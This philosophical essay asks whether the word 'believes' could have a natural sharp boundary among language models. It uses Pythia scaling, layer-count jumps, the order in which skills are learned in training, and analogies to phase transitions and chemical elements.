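The jump in the number of concepts between Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M looks striking, but even if the measuring method caused none of it, many other models could be built between the two. The depth goes from 12 layers to 24, and the width from 768 to 1,024. If attention heads keep their usual width of 64, this range includes 13 possible depths and 5 possible widths, which gives 63 designs besides the two existing models. Engineers could take much smaller steps by adding one unit at a time to the part of a layer that processes each token separately. Each unit would add only about 1,500 parameters to the smaller model's 85 million, so reaching the larger model's size would take about 141,000 additions.

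We can tell a steep curve from a real break by adding models between the two on either side of the jump and checking whether the largest gap between neighbours shrinks. The next table shows two hypothetical cases, a rise from 5% to 95% along an ordinary S-shaped curve and the same rise in a single break.

| Equal steps between the two ends | Largest gap on a steep curve | Largest gap with a break |
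|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 points | 90 points |
| 10 | 14 points | 90 points |
| 100 | 1.5 points | 90 points |
| 1,000 | 0.15 points | 90 points |

With only two models, the curves look the same. The test would also need many seeds at each size, because two models of the same size can differ by more than models of neighbouring sizes do on average.

A network's output probabilities depend continuously on its parameters. If we move the parameters gradually from one checkpoint of a model to the next, we know without an experiment that any score that depends continuously on those probabilities must pass through every value between the two checkpoints' scores. When a Pythia model suddenly learns to repeat a sequence, its score may jump in a single training step, but we can still build networks with intermediate scores by moving the parameters part of the way. A jump during training can therefore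 defeat a tolerance premise about training steps, but not one about sufficiently small changes to the parameters.

A defender of the natural-division argument can reply that a steep enough curve is sufficient, since even boiling may not be a perfect break. Physicists derive strictly sharp transitions by treating a system as if it had infinitely many particles, but a kettle has a finite number. *Less is Different* (2011) endorses Mainwood's proposal that a finite system undergoes such a transition if its infinite counterpart does. Taken literally, this would mean that a square of four magnetic atoms can undergo one. Requiring a larger system would exclude the square but leave vague how large the system must be. Mainwood accepts this vagueness, and so does *Less is Different*, since "boil" is already a vague word.

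This reply is fair, and it means that steepness alone doesn't rule out a natural division. But a kettle holds so many molecules that nobody will ever notice the difference between the water's transition and a perfectly sharp break, whereas researchers could train and test thousands of models between Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M in size.

There can be a natural division without a jump. *Emergence* (2025) explains that in a continuous phase transition, a quantity that measures order is zero on one side of a critical temperature and grows smoothly from zero on the other. Iron, for example, gradually loses its magnetism as it heats up and has none left above about 770 °C. The exam scores that stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 follow a similar curve. A word could refer to everything past such a point, and it would then have a sharp boundary even though neighbours on either side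 of it were almost identical. But scoring slightly above chance on an exam is not much like having beliefs, so the point where the scores start to rise is a poor candidate for the boundary of "believes".

### From two layers to three

In the addition task that Zhao and colleagues used, successful runs, meaning those that got at least 20% of the longer sums right, first appeared abruptly at three layers. So for this design, it is false that if two-layer networks can't learn to add, three-layer networks can't either. Layers come in whole numbers, as protons do, so there is no network between two layers and three that could make the change more gradual. If some two-layer networks can succeed, as one appendix suggests, the same point applies between one layer and two.

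"Can't" is slightly too strong, because 200 failures in 200 runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.5%. This is still the clearest case so far of a tolerance premise about a skill failing outright.

A sudden jump may separate two states on one route but not on another. At ordinary pressure, water boils at 100 °C and its density suddenly falls by a factor of about 1,600. If we instead raise the pressure above 221 times that of the atmosphere, then heat the water past 374 °C, and only then release the pressure, we still end up with steam, but the density falls smoothly throughout. *Emergence* describes this second route between liquid and gas, on which no property changes abruptly.

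We can get around the problem in a similar way with networks. We start with a trained two-layer network that can't add long numbers, and undo its training step by step until its weights are random. We then replace it with an untrained three-layer network. Neither network can add, so the extra layer makes no difference to the skill. Finally, we train the three-layer network until it can add long numbers. Any sudden improvement during this training happens within one design, so we can fill the gap with intermediate networks as before.

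We can also fade a layer in. A layer in a transformer adds something to the numbers it receives and passes on the total. Suppose we multiply the third layer's addition by a number t:

output = input + t × (what the layer adds).

When t is 1, the third layer works normally. When t is 0, it passes its input on unchanged, so the network behaves exactly like one with two layers. If we take a three-layer network that adds well and lower t from 1 to 0, its output probabilities change continuously. This follows from the network's design, but we can't tell from the design how steeply its performance would decline.

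Making networks wider would not avoid a step, because success also began abruptly at two heads per layer. Heads come in whole numbers too, but one could fade in a head the same way as a layer.

A sorites series can include things that nobody has made, so a network with a half-strength layer can belong to one even if no engineer would build it. The argument about baldness works even if nobody has ever had exactly 40,000 hairs.

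These routes show how layers differ from protons. Every route from platinum to gold includes the step from 78 protons to 79, and that step always makes the difference because being gold consists in having 79 protons. A route from a two-layer network to a three-layer one must also change the number of layers, but it can do so at a point where the change doesn't affect the skill. Neither being able to add nor believing something consists in having three layers. The break makes one premise of the sorites argument false for the series ordered by depth, so that argument fails. The argument for the series with the fading layer has no obviously false premise, and "can add" may be vague there. Similarly, "believes" could have a sharp boundary in one series of models and still be a vague word.

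### Skills that arrive in order

Belief involves several capacities, which may appear at different points. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked performance on 91 small tasks during the training of models from the OLMo, LLM360 and Pythia families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. It counted a skill as having appeared at the first checkpoint where the model got more than 80% of the answers exactly right.

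Copying came first. Changing letters to capitals, picking a fact out of a passage and working out whom a pronoun refers to also came early. Translation and recalling facts such as a country's capital tended to come later, and arithmetic in several steps later still. Skills that combine two others, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", came no earlier than their parts in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases the combination came before one of its parts, and in 3 it came before both.

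The models learned skills in a similar order. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation averaged 0.81, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. But when Liu and colleagues dated each skill by when a model reached 80% of its own best score, the average fell to 0.50. They suggest that a weak model can reach 80% of its low best score early, without having really learned the task.

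Their treatment of failures may also have raised the first figure. They put all the tasks a model never mastered at the end of its order, so two models that fail the same tasks automatically agree on that part of the order. If both models failed the same 30 of 90 tasks and the other 60 came in random order, the correlation would still be about 0.69. This can't be the whole explanation, because the average was higher, at 0.86, when the pass mark was 50%, even though models fail fewer tasks at that mark.

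A shared order is some evidence that the sequence reflects something about learning from text rather than an accident of one training run. This helps the natural-division argument, but it gives several possible boundaries instead of one. Taking in a fact from a passage, recalling a stored fact and judging whether a conclusion follows all seem relevant to belief, and these models did not acquire them all at once. Even skills that seem to arrive together may have arrived at different times, because the checkpoints were roughly 20 billion tokens apart (about 9,500 training steps for Pythia).

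Other research has found stages that a wide range of models go through. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) covers more than 1,400 checkpoints, including some from two non-transformer designs. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen tried to predict the probability that a model gave each word from three things: how common the word is, how often it follows the four words before it, and how close it is in meaning to its context. Except in the earliest training steps, these accounted for at least half of the variation, and for up to 98%.

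In the first phase, the models' predictions come to depend heavily on how common each word is. In the second, they depend less on this and more on the preceding four words. In the third, both influences level off. Michaelov and colleagues found these phases in every model, with almost no difference between seeds, though the timing varied. The larger Pythia models went through the phases earlier, but the larger of two GPT-2 models did so later.

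The first phase ends when the influence of word frequency peaks. The peak is an exact point on a smooth curve, so training has a natural landmark that involves no jump, and this landmark is much the same in very different networks. But a model at this peak mostly favours common words, which nobody would count as believing something. The third phase is a more promising place to look for belief, because the predictions of the largest Pythia models then depend less on the three simple measures and their test scores rise above those of smaller models. But that phase begins with a gradual slowing down and has no such landmark.

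### Which jump would matter for belief?

Suppose that a model's ability to copy jumps at step 1,000, its recall of facts at step 5,000 and its consistency at step 20,000. The way we use "believes" rules out the first jump as the start of belief, since a photocopier can copy. But it doesn't clearly settle whether belief starts at the second jump or the third, and measuring the jumps more precisely would not help.

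When a physicist of Newton's time spoke of "mass", the word did not distinguish between two quantities that relativity later separated. *Vagueness as Indeterminacy* points out that this doesn't seem to be vagueness, because the word definitely meant one or the other of the two. The paper also discusses an invented word, "child*", whose only borderline cases are sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds. "Child*" doesn't seem vague either, because its borderline cases begin and end at exact ages. If recall and consistency were the only two candidate meanings of "believes", the word would be like "child*". Models between steps 5,000 and 20,000 would be borderline cases, but there would be no doubt about which models those were.

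This would be important because it would remove the higher-order vagueness that remains a problem in other theories. But this works only if our use of the word "belief" leaves exactly two candidate meanings. With dozens of skills appearing at different times, it is probably vague which of them are relevant to belief, and if so, the borderline region again has vague boundaries.

We could also stop looking for a single boundary. *The Puzzle of Belief* argues that there are importantly different ways of believing, each with its own cluster of properties, and that researchers can discover them by experiment. If a jump marked the start of each cluster, we could give each its own precise word, as physicists did with mass. The ordinary word "believes" would still not refer to any one of them.

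The relevant division may lie outside the model. Zawidzki, discussing Krzysztof Posłajko's book *Unreal Beliefs*, defends the possibility that belief is a real kind that communities maintain, and that it consists of commitments people take on when they use language to coordinate. For example, someone who says that the chemist closes at six has to defend or withdraw the claim if a neighbour challenges it. On this view, a jump in abilities might make a network capable of keeping such commitments, but whether it has any would also depend on how people treat what it says.

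*Troubles With the Natural-Kind Approach to the Debate Over Reality of Belief* doubts that asking whether belief is a natural kind will settle much. Under weak accounts of natural kinds, we may be able to answer the question, but a yes would not show that the kind is real. Strong accounts don't describe kinds accurately. The natural-division argument has a similar difficulty. Every jump in the series qualifies if any cluster of skills can count as natural, but probably none does if only something like a proton count qualifies.

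Gold also suggests what better evidence would look like. Adding one proton to platinum changes its colour, density, melting point and chemistry together, so it hardly matters which of these we use to draw the line. For belief, the corresponding result would be a point where consistency, world representation and belief revision all jumped together, in the region where people already hesitate to say whether a model believes anything. The jumps would have to coincide across repeated runs and on different routes between the same models, with no comparable jump nearby.

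Researchers could look for a shared jump in Pythia's early training, where the saved checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 10,000 form nine intervals. If each of the three capacities jumped in a random interval, all three would jump in the same one in about 1 in 81 runs. A single coincidence would therefore be weak evidence, but the same result in several runs with different random seeds would be hard to explain by chance.

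A network's output depends continuously on its parameters, so there would still be networks in the middle of the jump. Researchers could build some of them and train each a little further. If the networks stayed where they were or drifted slowly, they would be ordinary borderline cases. If they all moved quickly to one side or the other, models would pass through the middle without staying there, and "believes" would be about as precise as "boils", which is much more precise than "tall" but still has borderline cases.
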